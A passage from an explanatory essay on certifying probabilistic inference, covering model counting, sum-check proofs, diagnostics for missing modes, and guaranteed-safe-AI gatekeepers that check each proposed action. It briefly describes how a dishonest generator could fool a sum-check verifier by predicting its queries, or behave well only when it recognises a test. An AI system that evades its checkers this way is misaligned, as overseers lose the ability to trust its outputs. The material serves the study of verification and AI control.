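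To turn this into a formula, let f mean that the pump has a fault. Let u mean that the light would come on if there were a fault, and v that it would come on if there were none. The light is on exactly when "(f and u) or (not f and v)" is true. Each variable has one weight for true and another for false: 0.1 and 0.9 for f, 0.9 and 0.1 for u, and 0.2 and 0.8 for v. If we see that the light is on, four assignments remain:

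| f | u | v | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 |
| true | true | false | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072 |
| false | true | true | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 |
| false | false | true | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018 |

The weights add up to 0.27, the normalizing constant. The weights of the two rows with a fault add up to 0.09, so the posterior probability of a fault is 0.09/0.27, or one third.

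Adding up the weights of all satisfying assignments is called weighted model counting, where a "model" is a satisfying assignment. It works for any network in which each node has finitely many values. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) describes one encoding for nodes with more than two values, which creates a separate true-or-false variable for each value. Each of the three factory machines would get its own variable.

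### Bounding what nobody proposed

Sometimes a checker does not need the whole sum. Suppose a generator proposes three hypotheses that cannot be true together. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the data.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Sum | 0.4 | | 0.111 |

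As in the factory example, the listed weights are enough for an upper bound: the first hypothesis has a posterior of at most 0.100/0.111, or about 0.90. A lower bound also requires a limit on the weight of the unseen hypotheses. All the priors add up to 1, so the unseen ones share 0.6. If none of them has a likelihood above L, they weigh at most 0.6 × L together, and the first hypothesis has a posterior of at least

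0.100 / (0.111 + 0.6 × L).

With L = 1, the lower bound is 0.14. This limit needs no proof, because a probability cannot exceed 1. But if the data are measurements on a continuous scale, the likelihood is a density, which can exceed 1, so the limit would need a proof. If someone proves that L is at most 0.02, the lower bound rises to 0.81. The generator's three weights are the same in both cases, so the improvement from a range of 0.14 to 0.90 to a range of 0.81 to 0.90 comes entirely from a proof about hypotheses the generator never listed.

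The branch-and-bound certificates that Bengio attributes to Dalrymple could supply such proofs one group at a time. Suppose that each component in the earlier forty-component machine is broken with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if component 7 is broken and 0.01 if it is working. The alarm sounds, and we want to know the probability that component 7 is the only broken one.

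Of the 1.1 trillion combinations, only 821 have two or fewer broken components. A checker can add their weights to get 0.01831. The combination in which only component 7 is broken has a weight of 0.00608, so its posterior is at most 0.332. The other combinations have a total prior of 0.0075, which the checker can find by subtraction without listing them. Using L = 1 for all of them gives a lower bound of 0.236 on the same posterior.

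The generator can improve this by splitting the remaining combinations into two groups:

- Component 7 is working: the total prior is 0.00692 and L is 0.01, so the group weighs at most 0.00007.
- Component 7 is broken: the total prior is 0.00058 and L is 1, so the group weighs at most 0.00058.

Their total weight is at most 0.00065 instead of 0.0075, and the lower bound rises to 0.321. This example is simple enough to solve exactly, and the true posterior is 0.322.

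The method works less well when the data are surprising. If the alarm sounded only one time in a million, a leftover weight of 0.00065 could far outweigh everything on the list, and the generator would have to keep splitting. In the worst case it would split until every group was a single combination, which is the enumeration the method is meant to avoid.

### A circuit that covers every case

In other problems, a generator can compute the whole sum in a form that a checker can follow. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, present a certificate format for this called CPOG. It starts from the output of an existing program, D4, which turns a formula into a circuit of ANDs and ORs. The circuit has to obey two rules:

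- The parts of an AND have no variables in common, so their probabilities multiply.
- The parts of an OR are never true together, so their probabilities add.

One of their examples has four variables, here called a, b, c and d. The formula requires that c and d have the same value and that a and b are not both true. The circuit first defines E as "(c and d) or (not c and not d)". The whole formula is then "(not a and E) or (a and not b and E)".

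If each variable is true with probability 1/2, E has probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The two branches have probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 3/8, so 6 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula. If we change the probability of a to 0.1 and of b to 0.3, the same circuit gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.485. E appears in both branches, but a program has to evaluate it only once. In large circuits, this sharing can replace a sum over trillions of cases with a much shorter calculation.

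A CPOG certificate contains the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. The checker confirms that

1. the circuit obeys the two rules,
2. every assignment that satisfies the formula makes the circuit true, and
3. every assignment that makes the circuit true satisfies the formula.

The second check rules out missing modes. If the generator omitted the branch in which a is true, the circuit would still satisfy the rules and contain only valid solutions, but the count would be 4 instead of 6.

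The second check is also the hardest to supply a proof for. When Bryant and colleagues could not generate the whole proof, they tried to generate one for just the third check. With that proof alone, the circuit's total is a lower bound on the true sum, which is enough to give an upper bound on a posterior, as with the three listed hypotheses.

A checked circuit can answer many questions. To find the normalizing constant for particular data, we set to zero the weight of anything the data rule out and evaluate the circuit again. People with different priors can use the same circuit and certificate with different weights, as long as the priors differ only in their numbers and not in which quantities influence which.

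The rules for such certificates are hard to get right. The formula "a or c" has six solutions over the variables a, b and c. Adding the clause "b or not c" leaves it solvable but cuts the number of solutions to four. DRAT, the format used for the Pythagorean triples proof, permits this step because a refutation only has to avoid making a solvable formula unsolvable. An earlier certificate system for D4 relied on a DRAT checker, and Bryant and colleagues confirmed that a faulty or malicious generator could use this to get a wrong circuit accepted. They also found an exploitable gap in their own rules while proving their checker correct in Lean.

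### What a certified count costs

Bryant and colleagues tested CPOG on 180 formulas from a 2022 model-counting competition. D4 produced circuits for 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each. Of these circuits, 111 passed the full check, seven had only the one-sided proof, and five had no usable proof. Generating and checking a full proof typically took 12.5 times as long as producing the circuit, and some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes. These tests used a fast C checker that had not been proved correct. On most problems of any size, the checker verified in Lean took up to about four times as long.

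A CPOG checker outputs a count for a formula file, but the formula might not describe the objects the user wanted to count. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that turns the certificate into a Lean theorem. The user proves in Lean that the formula's solutions correspond one to one with the objects. Lean then runs a verified checker on the certificate, and the final theorem gives the number of objects.

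Their largest example concerns Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids with eight symbols, each appearing once in every row and column. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them. The proof combines 737 separate counts, whose certificates take up 7.9 terabytes.

| Stage for the Latin squares | Hours |
|---|---|
| Counting with D4 | 10 |
| Generating the certificates | 135 |
| Checking them in Lean | 90 |

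Checking the proofs took about nine times as long as counting, and another program first had to write them, which took even longer. Fichte and Szeider suggest extending a counting program to write its proof during the search, as SAT solvers do.

On the competition formulas, the tool proved 96 of the 180 counts, and eight more with a longer time limit. D4 ran out of time on 57 formulas, and the certificate generator failed on another 26. The checker timed out on one and rejected none.

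They also found that the unverified C checker reported the wrong count for 7 of 91 valid certificates. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. An error this small would hardly matter in a posterior. The fault was in how the checker simplified fractions, and changing one line fixed it. The verified checker got every count right, although its correctness proof had relied on two lemmas that were unproved until Fichte and Szeider proved them.

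The Lean theorems require trusting more software than ordinary ones do, because Lean runs the checker as compiled code. In a proof of the number of ways to cover a 4 × 4 board with dominoes, compiled code checked the main part in 16 milliseconds, while the kernel alone took 24 seconds. On a 6 × 6 board, the kernel needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory. The tool handles only unweighted counts so far, so the verified checker from Bryant and colleagues is more useful for the weighted sums behind a posterior.

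### Questioning the generator

Someone with a laptop cannot do much with a certificate of several terabytes. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, avoids the need for one. The checker asks the generator a series of random questions, and a false answer will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. (Complexity theorists call the two sides the verifier and the prover.)

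*Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains that the sumcheck protocol came out of an attempt to show that interactive proofs could handle #P. The protocol led to Adi Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs can handle every yes-or-no question a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x₁ or x₂" becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if either variable is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its values for the four possible inputs add up to 3. The checker and the generator do all their arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

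In the first round, the generator replaces x₁ with a variable T and adds up the cases x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which gives T + (T + 1 − T) = T + 1. The checker confirms that the values at T = 0 and T = 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number from 0 to 16 for x₁, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the claim for the next round. The table shows one run with an honest generator and one with a generator that falsely claims a total of 4. In both runs, the checker happens to pick 5 and then 9.

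| Step | Honest generator | Dishonest generator |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 3 | 4 |
| First polynomial | T + 1 | 2T + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Value at x₁ = 5, the new claim | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4T | 5 + T |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Value at x₂ = 9 | −31, or 3 modulo 17 | 14 |
| Checker's own value of x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 3 | 3 |
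| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The dishonest generator passes every test until the last. To support a false total, it has to send a false polynomial. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so 2T + 1 agrees with the correct T + 1 at only one of the 17 values, T = 0. If the checker had picked 0, the remaining claim would have been true, and the generator could have answered honestly from then on. It has one such chance in each round, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/17, about 12 per cent.

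In general, the chance of error is at most the number of variables times the highest power of any one variable, divided by the modulus. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a machine-checked proof of such a bound. A large modulus makes the chance negligible. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 as the modulus for problems with up to 400 variables, which keeps the chance of accepting a false total below one in 10¹⁵.

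The modulus also has to be larger than the total. Modulo 17, for example, the checker could not distinguish 3 from 20. To use the protocol for probabilities, we would first scale them to whole numbers and then choose a prime larger than any possible total.

The problems that Shu and colleagues set are sums of the kind needed for a posterior. Each consists of small tables that involve a few variables each. The weight of a combination of values is the product of the matching table entries, and the normalizing constant is the total weight of all combinations, of which there are at least 2²⁸⁸. The checker performs one small check per variable and evaluates the tables at a single point, without ever computing this total. Running the protocol once for each of the two sums would therefore certify a posterior, apart from the tiny chance of error.

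The record of such a conversation can convince only people who trust that the questions were random, so it is not a certificate. If the dishonest generator had known that the checker would pick 5, it could have sent 11 − T as its first polynomial. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17, and the value at 5 is 6, the same as for the correct polynomial. The generator could then have answered honestly from that point on, and the checker would have accepted its false total. A CPOG certificate does not depend on random questions, and anyone can check it again years later.

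### What the generator has to pay

Sum-check leaves the checker little work, but the generator still has to compute the sum. For the forty-component machine, a generator that tried every combination would go through about a trillion in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) blames such naive generators for the lack of practical use of interactive proofs.

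The program blic counts solutions with binary decision diagrams, which are compressed versions of a formula's truth table. It reuses the intermediate results of the count to respond to the checker's queries. The extra work grows in proportion to the work of counting, so a generator that can compute the count can usually prove it too. The checker's running time was negligible, and its chance of error was at most one in 10¹⁰. Repeating the protocol reduces that chance further. The method fails when the diagrams become too large for the generator to compute the count.

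A generator may also find a shortcut that the checker doesn't need to be programmed to recognize. In one of the problems from Shu and colleagues, the tables seem to tie 384 variables together, but each table is a product of two factors, one for each of its variables. The total is therefore a product of 384 simple sums, which a computer can work out almost instantly.

Shu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find such shortcuts and then answer the checker's questions. The test had 40 interactive tasks, including seven sum-check problems. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra in about nine. In one set of runs, Sol found the right method but still failed in eight tasks, and Terra did the same in seven. Terra's score rose from 9 to 22 when it received a description of how each problem had been built and a strategy for solving it.

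## How approximate posteriors are tested, and what the tests miss

A generator that uses a CPOG certificate or the sum-check protocol has to compute the whole sum. This is impossible for most models scientists use, so they use approximate posteriors instead. The traditional method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the hypotheses that spends more time on those with larger unnormalized weights. It only compares weights with each other, so it doesn't need the normalizing constant. Variational inference is usually faster. It searches a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, for the one that best matches the posterior. Both methods normally start from scratch with each new data set.

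### Training a network to infer

Amortized inference instead does most of the computation in advance, while the neural network is being trained. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to a scientist who spends two decades at school and can then answer hard questions much faster. They would keep the world model, which determines how well each hypothesis fits, separate from the network that looks for good hypotheses. The network can then train on any number of invented questions, because the world model can score its answers.

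Bengio's laboratory developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for this purpose. A GFlowNet builds a hypothesis in small steps, as one could build a molecule one atom at a time. Researchers have used GFlowNets in drug discovery and to infer which variables cause which.

The name comes from treating weight like water in branching pipes. Suppose a machine has two components and four possible states:

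- Both components work: weight 1.
- Only the second is broken: weight 2.
- Only the first is broken: weight 1.
- Both are broken: weight 4.

A perfectly trained network sends out 8 units of flow, 3 towards "the first works" and 5 towards "the first is broken". It then splits the 5, sending 1 to "only the first is broken" and 4 to "both broken". It therefore reaches "both broken" with probability 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, which is the correct posterior. The total flow of 8 is the normalizing constant.

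Training adjusts the flows until they balance at the junctions the network visits. If the network never samples the branch where the first component is broken, training can end with a total flow of 3, divided into 1 and 2. These flows balance at every junction the network visits, but they leave out five-eighths of the posterior.

### Three errors in one table

Bengio's three kinds of error were missing modes, spurious modes (bad hypotheses that the network rates as plausible) and slightly wrong probabilities. In the factory example, a network would miss a mode if it never proposed machine C, and would have a spurious mode if it proposed a machine D that was switched off when the factory made the part.

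| Machine | Unnormalized weight | Network's probability | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.0120 |
| C | 0.010 | 0 | – |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column is the importance weight. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, every weight would equal the normalizing constant. A checker can compute the weight of any sample the network draws, provided the network also outputs the probability it assigned to that sample.

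D's importance weight of 0 shows that it is spurious. The small difference between A's and B's weights shows that the network's probabilities for them are slightly wrong. The checker can correct both errors by weighting each draw by its importance weight, which restores the ratio of five to six between A and B. But the network never draws C, so the checker never computes a weight for it. As a result, the average importance weight over many draws is 0.011 instead of the true normalizing constant, 0.021.

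Bengio notes that training can also use such checks, because a hypothesis that does not fit the data gives the network an immediate signal to drop it.

### A posterior with half of it missing

Someone could list all the machines in the factory example, but nobody can list every value of a continuous quantity, so a missing mode can be impossible to notice.

Suppose an object lies somewhere on a line, and our prior for its position is uniform from −40 to 60. A sensor at position 10 measures the distance to the object with a standard error of 1, but does not detect which side the object is on. The sensor reads 10. The posterior is very nearly an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred on 0 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. The normalizing constant is 0.02, with 0.01 from each side.

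Now suppose the approximation is only the bell curve at 0. Every draw below 10 has an importance weight of exactly 0.01, and a perfect approximation would also produce equal weights. The checker would estimate the normalizing constant as 0.01, half its true value, with no sign of error.

More draws would not help. The chance that a draw lies beyond 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so a computer making a billion draws a second would take about four million years to produce one. MCMC can fail in the same way. If its random walk starts near 0 and takes short steps, it can reach the other side only by passing through positions near 10, where the posterior density is e⁻⁵⁰ times its peak. A common precaution is to run several walks and check whether they agree, but they will also agree if they all started on the same side.

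Drawing from a wider distribution helps. With a standard deviation of 10 around 0, about 2 per cent of draws would fall between 18 and 22. This works well in one dimension, but if the object had twenty coordinates and the missing mode were at 20 in every one, the chance of a draw falling between 18 and 22 in all of them would be about 10⁻³³.

### The largest importance weights

In real approximations, a few draws usually have importance weights far above the rest, which suggests that the approximation gives too little probability to part of the posterior. A simple weighted average then depends almost entirely on those few draws.

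The Pareto diagnostic measures how serious this is. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) uses it to test variational inference. The diagnostic fits a standard curve for extreme values to the 300 largest importance weights from 10,000 draws. The fit gives a number, k̂, which is larger when extreme weights are more common. When k̂ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and averages converge quickly. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which introduced the diagnostic, found that averages were still usable up to about 0.7 and unreliable above that.

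In one experiment, Yao and colleagues fitted a model to leukaemia data with 7,129 measurements for each of 72 cases. Variational inference took a few minutes and MCMC took hours, but k̂ was 9.8, so the variational approximation was far from the posterior. Some of the model's parameters had posteriors with two peaks, which a single bell curve cannot match. In another experiment, on the effects of coaching in eight schools, k̂ was 1.00. Rewriting the model in a mathematically equivalent form reduced it to 0.64. In a third, letting the software stop early, at its default setting, raised k̂ from 0.61 to 4.4.

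The leukaemia result shows that the diagnostic can catch a missing mode when the approximation is also poor where it does sample. Yao and colleagues think this is typical, but they also give a counterexample, a posterior with 80 per cent of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20 per cent in another at 3. An approximation that covers only one peak gets constant importance weights and a perfect k of 0, as the sensor example would.

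### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound on the normalizing constant would show how much an estimate of 0.01 might miss. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, explain that an upper bound is harder to get than a lower bound because it has to rule out undiscovered weight.

The method needs one exact draw from the posterior, which is unavailable for real data but easy to get for simulated data. If a program draws a hypothesis from the prior and then simulates data from that hypothesis, the hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior for those data.

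In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Make draws from the approximation and average the logarithms of their importance weights. The expected result is at most the logarithm of the normalizing constant.
2. Do the same with exact draws from the posterior. The expected result is at least the logarithm of the normalizing constant.
3. Subtract. The expected gap measures how far the approximation is from the posterior.

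For the sensor, with natural logarithms, the approximation's own draws give −4.6 and exact draws give about 95.4 on average. The true value, −3.9, is between them, but a gap of 100 shows that something is badly wrong. About half of the exact draws fall near 0 and don't expose the problem, so one simulated reading might miss it. With ten readings, the chance of missing it would be 1 in 1,024.

The full method replaces the single jump from prior to posterior with hundreds or thousands of small steps, each giving the data slightly more influence. Running the steps forwards from the prior gives the lower bound, and running them backwards from the exact draw gives the upper bound. Both bounds are random, but the forward estimate has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being more than 100 times too high, and the two bounds meet with enough computing.

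Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams tried this on three models, using simulated tables of 50 rows and 25 columns. In each case the bounds agreed to within one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.7. This let them grade eight common ways of estimating the constant. An estimate had to be within about ten units of the true value to be useful for choosing between models. On one model, the forward method got within nine units in 1.6 seconds, and no other method matched that in up to 20 minutes. One was more than 1,000 units too low. They also warn that very different methods have sometimes agreed closely on an answer that was far from the truth.

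Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved that the gap in the full method sets an upper limit on the error in the final draws. They compared this limit with the true error on grids small enough for exact calculation. On a grid with four regions separated by a barrier, the true error was 1.085 and the limit was 1.184. On an easier grid, the true error was 0.005 and the limit was 0.07, more than ten times higher but still low enough to show that the approximation was good. They also used the method to find a bug in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models.

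A proposed heuristic for real data is to fit the model, simulate similar data from the fitted model, and check that the forward runs behave alike on both datasets. If the real data produce a mode that the simulated data lack, both sets of runs may look equally good even when the real-data runs have missed that mode.

### Ranking the truth among the draws

Simulated data allow another test, which works even if the network cannot report the probabilities of its draws. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set it out roughly as follows:

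1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Give the data to the inference method and take 100 draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 100 are below the true value. This is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat thousands of times.

If the method is exact, the true value is one more draw from the same posterior, so all ranks from 0 to 100 are equally likely. In 10,000 repetitions, each rank should occur about 99 times. Too many ranks at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, too many in the middle mean they are too wide, and a lopsided pattern indicates bias.

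Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on a simple regression, which fits a straight line to data. Variational inference in Stan, a widely used statistics package, got the slope badly wrong, while Stan's MCMC method passed. They also tested a fast approximation for mapping HIV in Kenya on 1,000 simulated surveys and found a slight bias. They considered the method good enough for Kenya, where about 5.4 per cent of people had the virus, but not for a country like Australia, with 0.1 per cent.

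This test would catch the faulty sensor software immediately. About half of the simulated objects would be to the right of the sensor and so would rank above all 100 draws. Rank 100 would therefore come up in about half the runs instead of once in 101 runs.

The test catches the error because the software makes it with every reading. Suppose instead that the sensor normally reports the correct side but loses this information one time in 10,000, and that the software leaves out a mode only in those cases. A test with 1,000 repetitions has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. Even if it did, one extra rank of 100 would not stand out, because about ten would occur by chance. Talts and colleagues say that the test offers no guarantee about any single observation.

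The usual version also checks one quantity at a time. If two components always fail together, an approximation can give each the right probability of failure, wrongly treat them as independent, and still pass. Ranking the number of broken components would expose the error, but only if the tester thinks to check that quantity.

The usual version of the test also passes a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior. Suppose a component is broken with probability 1/2, and a warning light is right 90 per cent of the time. A network that ignores the light and draws "broken" half the time still draws it as often as the component is actually broken, so the ranks are evenly spread.

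Modrák, Moon and colleagues close this gap in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) by ranking quantities that also depend on the data. They mainly recommend ranking the probability of the data under each hypothesis. In the warning-light example, the observed light is more probable under the true state than under the state drawn by the network in 45 per cent of cases, and less probable in 5 per cent. With a correct posterior, both figures would be 9 per cent. With suitable quantities and enough repetitions, the test can in principle detect any mismatch.

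These tests assume that the simulator resembles the world. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tests neural posteriors when that assumption fails, using 1,000 pairs of known parameters and observations, with 500 draws for each pair. On a simple task with bell-curve distributions, networks trained only on simulations did not produce evenly distributed ranks. Methods also trained on 1,000 calibration pairs came close. This remedy requires real cases with known parameters, which are unavailable for many scientific questions.

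### Comparing slopes

Kernel Stein discrepancy needs no exact draws, and it can test the actual posterior instead of simulated ones. It uses the slope of the log posterior density. The normalizing constant shifts the log density up or down by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't affect the slope.

The statistician Charles Stein found that, for any suitable smooth function g, the average of (slope of the log density × g) + (rate of change of g) is zero over draws from the exact distribution. For a bell curve centered at 0 with standard deviation 1, that slope at x is −x. If g(x) = x, the quantity to average is 1 − x², and the average of x² is 1, so the result is zero. If the approximation's standard deviation is 2, the average of x² is 4, and the result is −3. The test searches a large family of functions, defined by a formula called a kernel, for the one with the largest discrepancy.

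Jackson Gorham and Lester Mackey published an early version in 2015. Grosse and colleagues pointed out the following year that its strong guarantee excluded posteriors with several modes, where a guarantee would be most useful. In 2017 Gorham and Mackey showed that, in three or more dimensions, the score from some popular kernels can fall towards zero even when the samples never approach the posterior. They also identified a kernel that avoids this for a broad class of distributions, including many with several modes.

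That guarantee applies as the score approaches zero, and can't be used to predict how large the score will be when a mode is missing. In the sensor example, the slope near 0 is −x whether or not there is another mode at 20. For any function g that stays between −1 and 1, the discrepancy is less than 10⁻²¹, far too small to measure. A sample with 99 per cent of its draws around 0 and 1 per cent around 20 would also score almost perfectly, because the slopes within each mode barely depend on that mode's weight.

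### Why approximation doesn't remove the difficulty

One might hope that a rough answer would be much easier to compute or check than an exact one. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even rough approximation is NP-hard in general. A small change to the earlier alarm example shows why:

1. Keep the rule that, if the extra coin lands heads, the alarm sounds whenever the random assignment satisfies the formula.
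2. If it lands tails, require all the variables to be true, as before, and also require ten further coins to land heads. This makes an alarm with tails 1,024 times less likely.
3. If the formula has no solution, the posterior probability of heads is 0. If it has at least one, the posterior is at least 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.
4. An approximation within 0.49 of the right answer would therefore tell us whether the formula has a solution.

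The same example shows a limit on what certificates can do. If every posterior near 0 had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, then every formula without a solution would have one too, and most researchers doubt that.

The hard cases depend on events with extremely small probabilities. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave an efficient method for networks with no probabilities close to 0 and only a few observations.

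Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis worked out how many draws importance sampling needs. Let D be the divergence defined as the average, over the true posterior, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the posterior's density to the approximation's. If the logarithm does not vary too much around its average, about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient.

For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are d apart, D is d²/2. If d is 2, D is also 2 and about seven draws are enough. D adds up over independent dimensions. If the approximation is off by 0.5 in each of 100 dimensions, D is 12.5 and it takes about 270,000 draws. If it is off by 1 in each, D is 50 and it takes about 5 × 10²¹. The mode at 20 in the sensor example is 20 away from the approximation, so D for that mode alone is 200 and it takes about 7 × 10⁸⁶ draws.

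### Testers with extra access

These limits apply to a tester that can only observe the generator's draws and compute their weights. A tester that can also request other kinds of information can do much better.

Suppose a program claims to choose uniformly from N possibilities. Using ordinary draws alone, a tester needs a number proportional to the square root of N to tell a uniform sampler from one that is far from uniform. With 2⁴⁰ possibilities that is about a million draws, and with 2¹⁰⁰ it is about 10¹⁵. Sourav Chakraborty and Kuldeep Meel's tester, Barbarik, needs a number that does not depend on N. It tests programs that choose random solutions to Boolean formulas:

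1. Take one solution from the program under test and one from a slower reference sampler that is known to be uniform.
2. Build a new formula whose solutions all correspond to one or other of these two, in equal numbers.
3. Run the program under test on the new formula many times.
4. If it strongly favours one of the two, reject it.

A version for weighted solutions followed in 2020. An analogous test would quickly reveal the sensor software's error. The reference draw would be near 20 about half the time, and given that position and one near 0, the software would always choose the one near 0.

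Barbarik needs a small number of draws from a trustworthy sampler. It must also be able to restrict the program being tested to two options, which it does with a new formula, and it assumes that the program behaves on this formula as it would on the original. A dishonest generator could recognize the test and behave well only during it.

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied a related setting in their 2021 work on interactive proofs for machine learning. An untrusted generator proposes a rule for labelling data, along with a claim that no rule in a given class does much better. Testing the proposed rule on fresh examples is easy, but it is harder to rule out a better rule that nobody mentioned, which is much like ruling out a missing mode.

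For one family of classes, the checker needs only about the square root of the number of examples that learning would take. For another, the generator must be able to request the label of any example it chooses, but the checker needs only random examples. In outline, the checker has the generator label many examples, including some whose labels the checker already has. The generator can't distinguish those from the rest, so any false label it gives might be detected. For some other classes, however, checking takes about as many examples as learning, no matter how many messages the checker and generator exchange.

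The checker in these protocols needs some examples that the generator cannot tamper with. The protocols certify that a single rule is close to the best available. A posterior is a stronger claim because it gives the relative weight of all the rules that fit.

### When a test costs less than the inference

Checking a network's draws for spurious hypotheses and wrong ratios nearly always takes little computation, because each draw requires only one weight. Whether it is worth testing for missing modes depends on how often someone will use the inference method. If one MCMC run takes an hour, testing the method on 1,000 simulated data sets takes 1,000 hours, which is a lot of computation for a single answer. A trained network that takes a hundredth of a second per data set can complete the same test in ten seconds.

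Testing is therefore most clearly useful for amortized inference, since one test can cover millions of later uses. But the test measures average performance. A network that leaves out an important mode for one data set in 10,000 would probably pass, and if it then processed a million data sets a day, about 100 of its posteriors each day would be badly wrong. The importance weights might expose some of these errors, but the weights would look perfect wherever the missing mode was as isolated as the one at 20.

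## From a checked inference to a bound on harm

A method's good average record is not enough for deciding whether to release a pesticide, so the most ambitious proposals check each action separately. An AI system proposes an action, and a gatekeeper allows it only if a checked argument shows that the probability of harm is below a set limit.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework for this. (Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors.) It has three components:

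- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

A water tank shows how the three fit together. Each minute the level rises one notch with probability 1/3 and falls one notch with probability 2/3. It is now at notch 3, the tank overflows at notch 10, and the pump shuts down if the tank empties. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. As a certificate, the generator offers the formula V = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰, where x is the level. The checker confirms that

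1. V is never negative, and equals 1 when the tank overflows, and
2. V does not rise on average, since 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V.

A quantity with these properties has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. V starts at 1/128, so the chance of an overflow is at most 0.78 per cent. The exact chance is 0.68 per cent. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, suggests training neural networks to find such certificates for systems too complicated to solve by hand.

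The certificate depends entirely on the world model. If rain actually makes the level rise half the time, the chance of an overflow is 30 per cent, but the checker will still accept the proof based on a model in which the level rises less often.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from 0 to 10 and think strong guarantees need at least level 8. A method that would reach the right answer with unlimited computing is only at level 6, because nobody knows how far off its answer is when they stop it. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, as in the tank example.

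Their examples vary widely in difficulty. Translating a program from one language to another requires a world model of little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. To screen DNA orders, the model must cover how molecular structure relates to disease, which is most of what Hatfield-Dodds thought would take a thousand years.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that acts once a second for a day, n is 86,400, and ε must be below about one in 8.6 million to keep this probability above 99 per cent. Establishing that by observation with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300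 days without a single error, in unchanged conditions.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant effect of every permitted action. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that a conventional checker can't use.

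Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and useful to a regulator, but the assumptions may still be wrong. They suggest approving a system for a limited time, monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup controller ready.

### Many hypotheses and one cautious rule

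Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask what can be guaranteed when nobody knows which world model is right. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote may overrule that member, but an action is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member thinks so.

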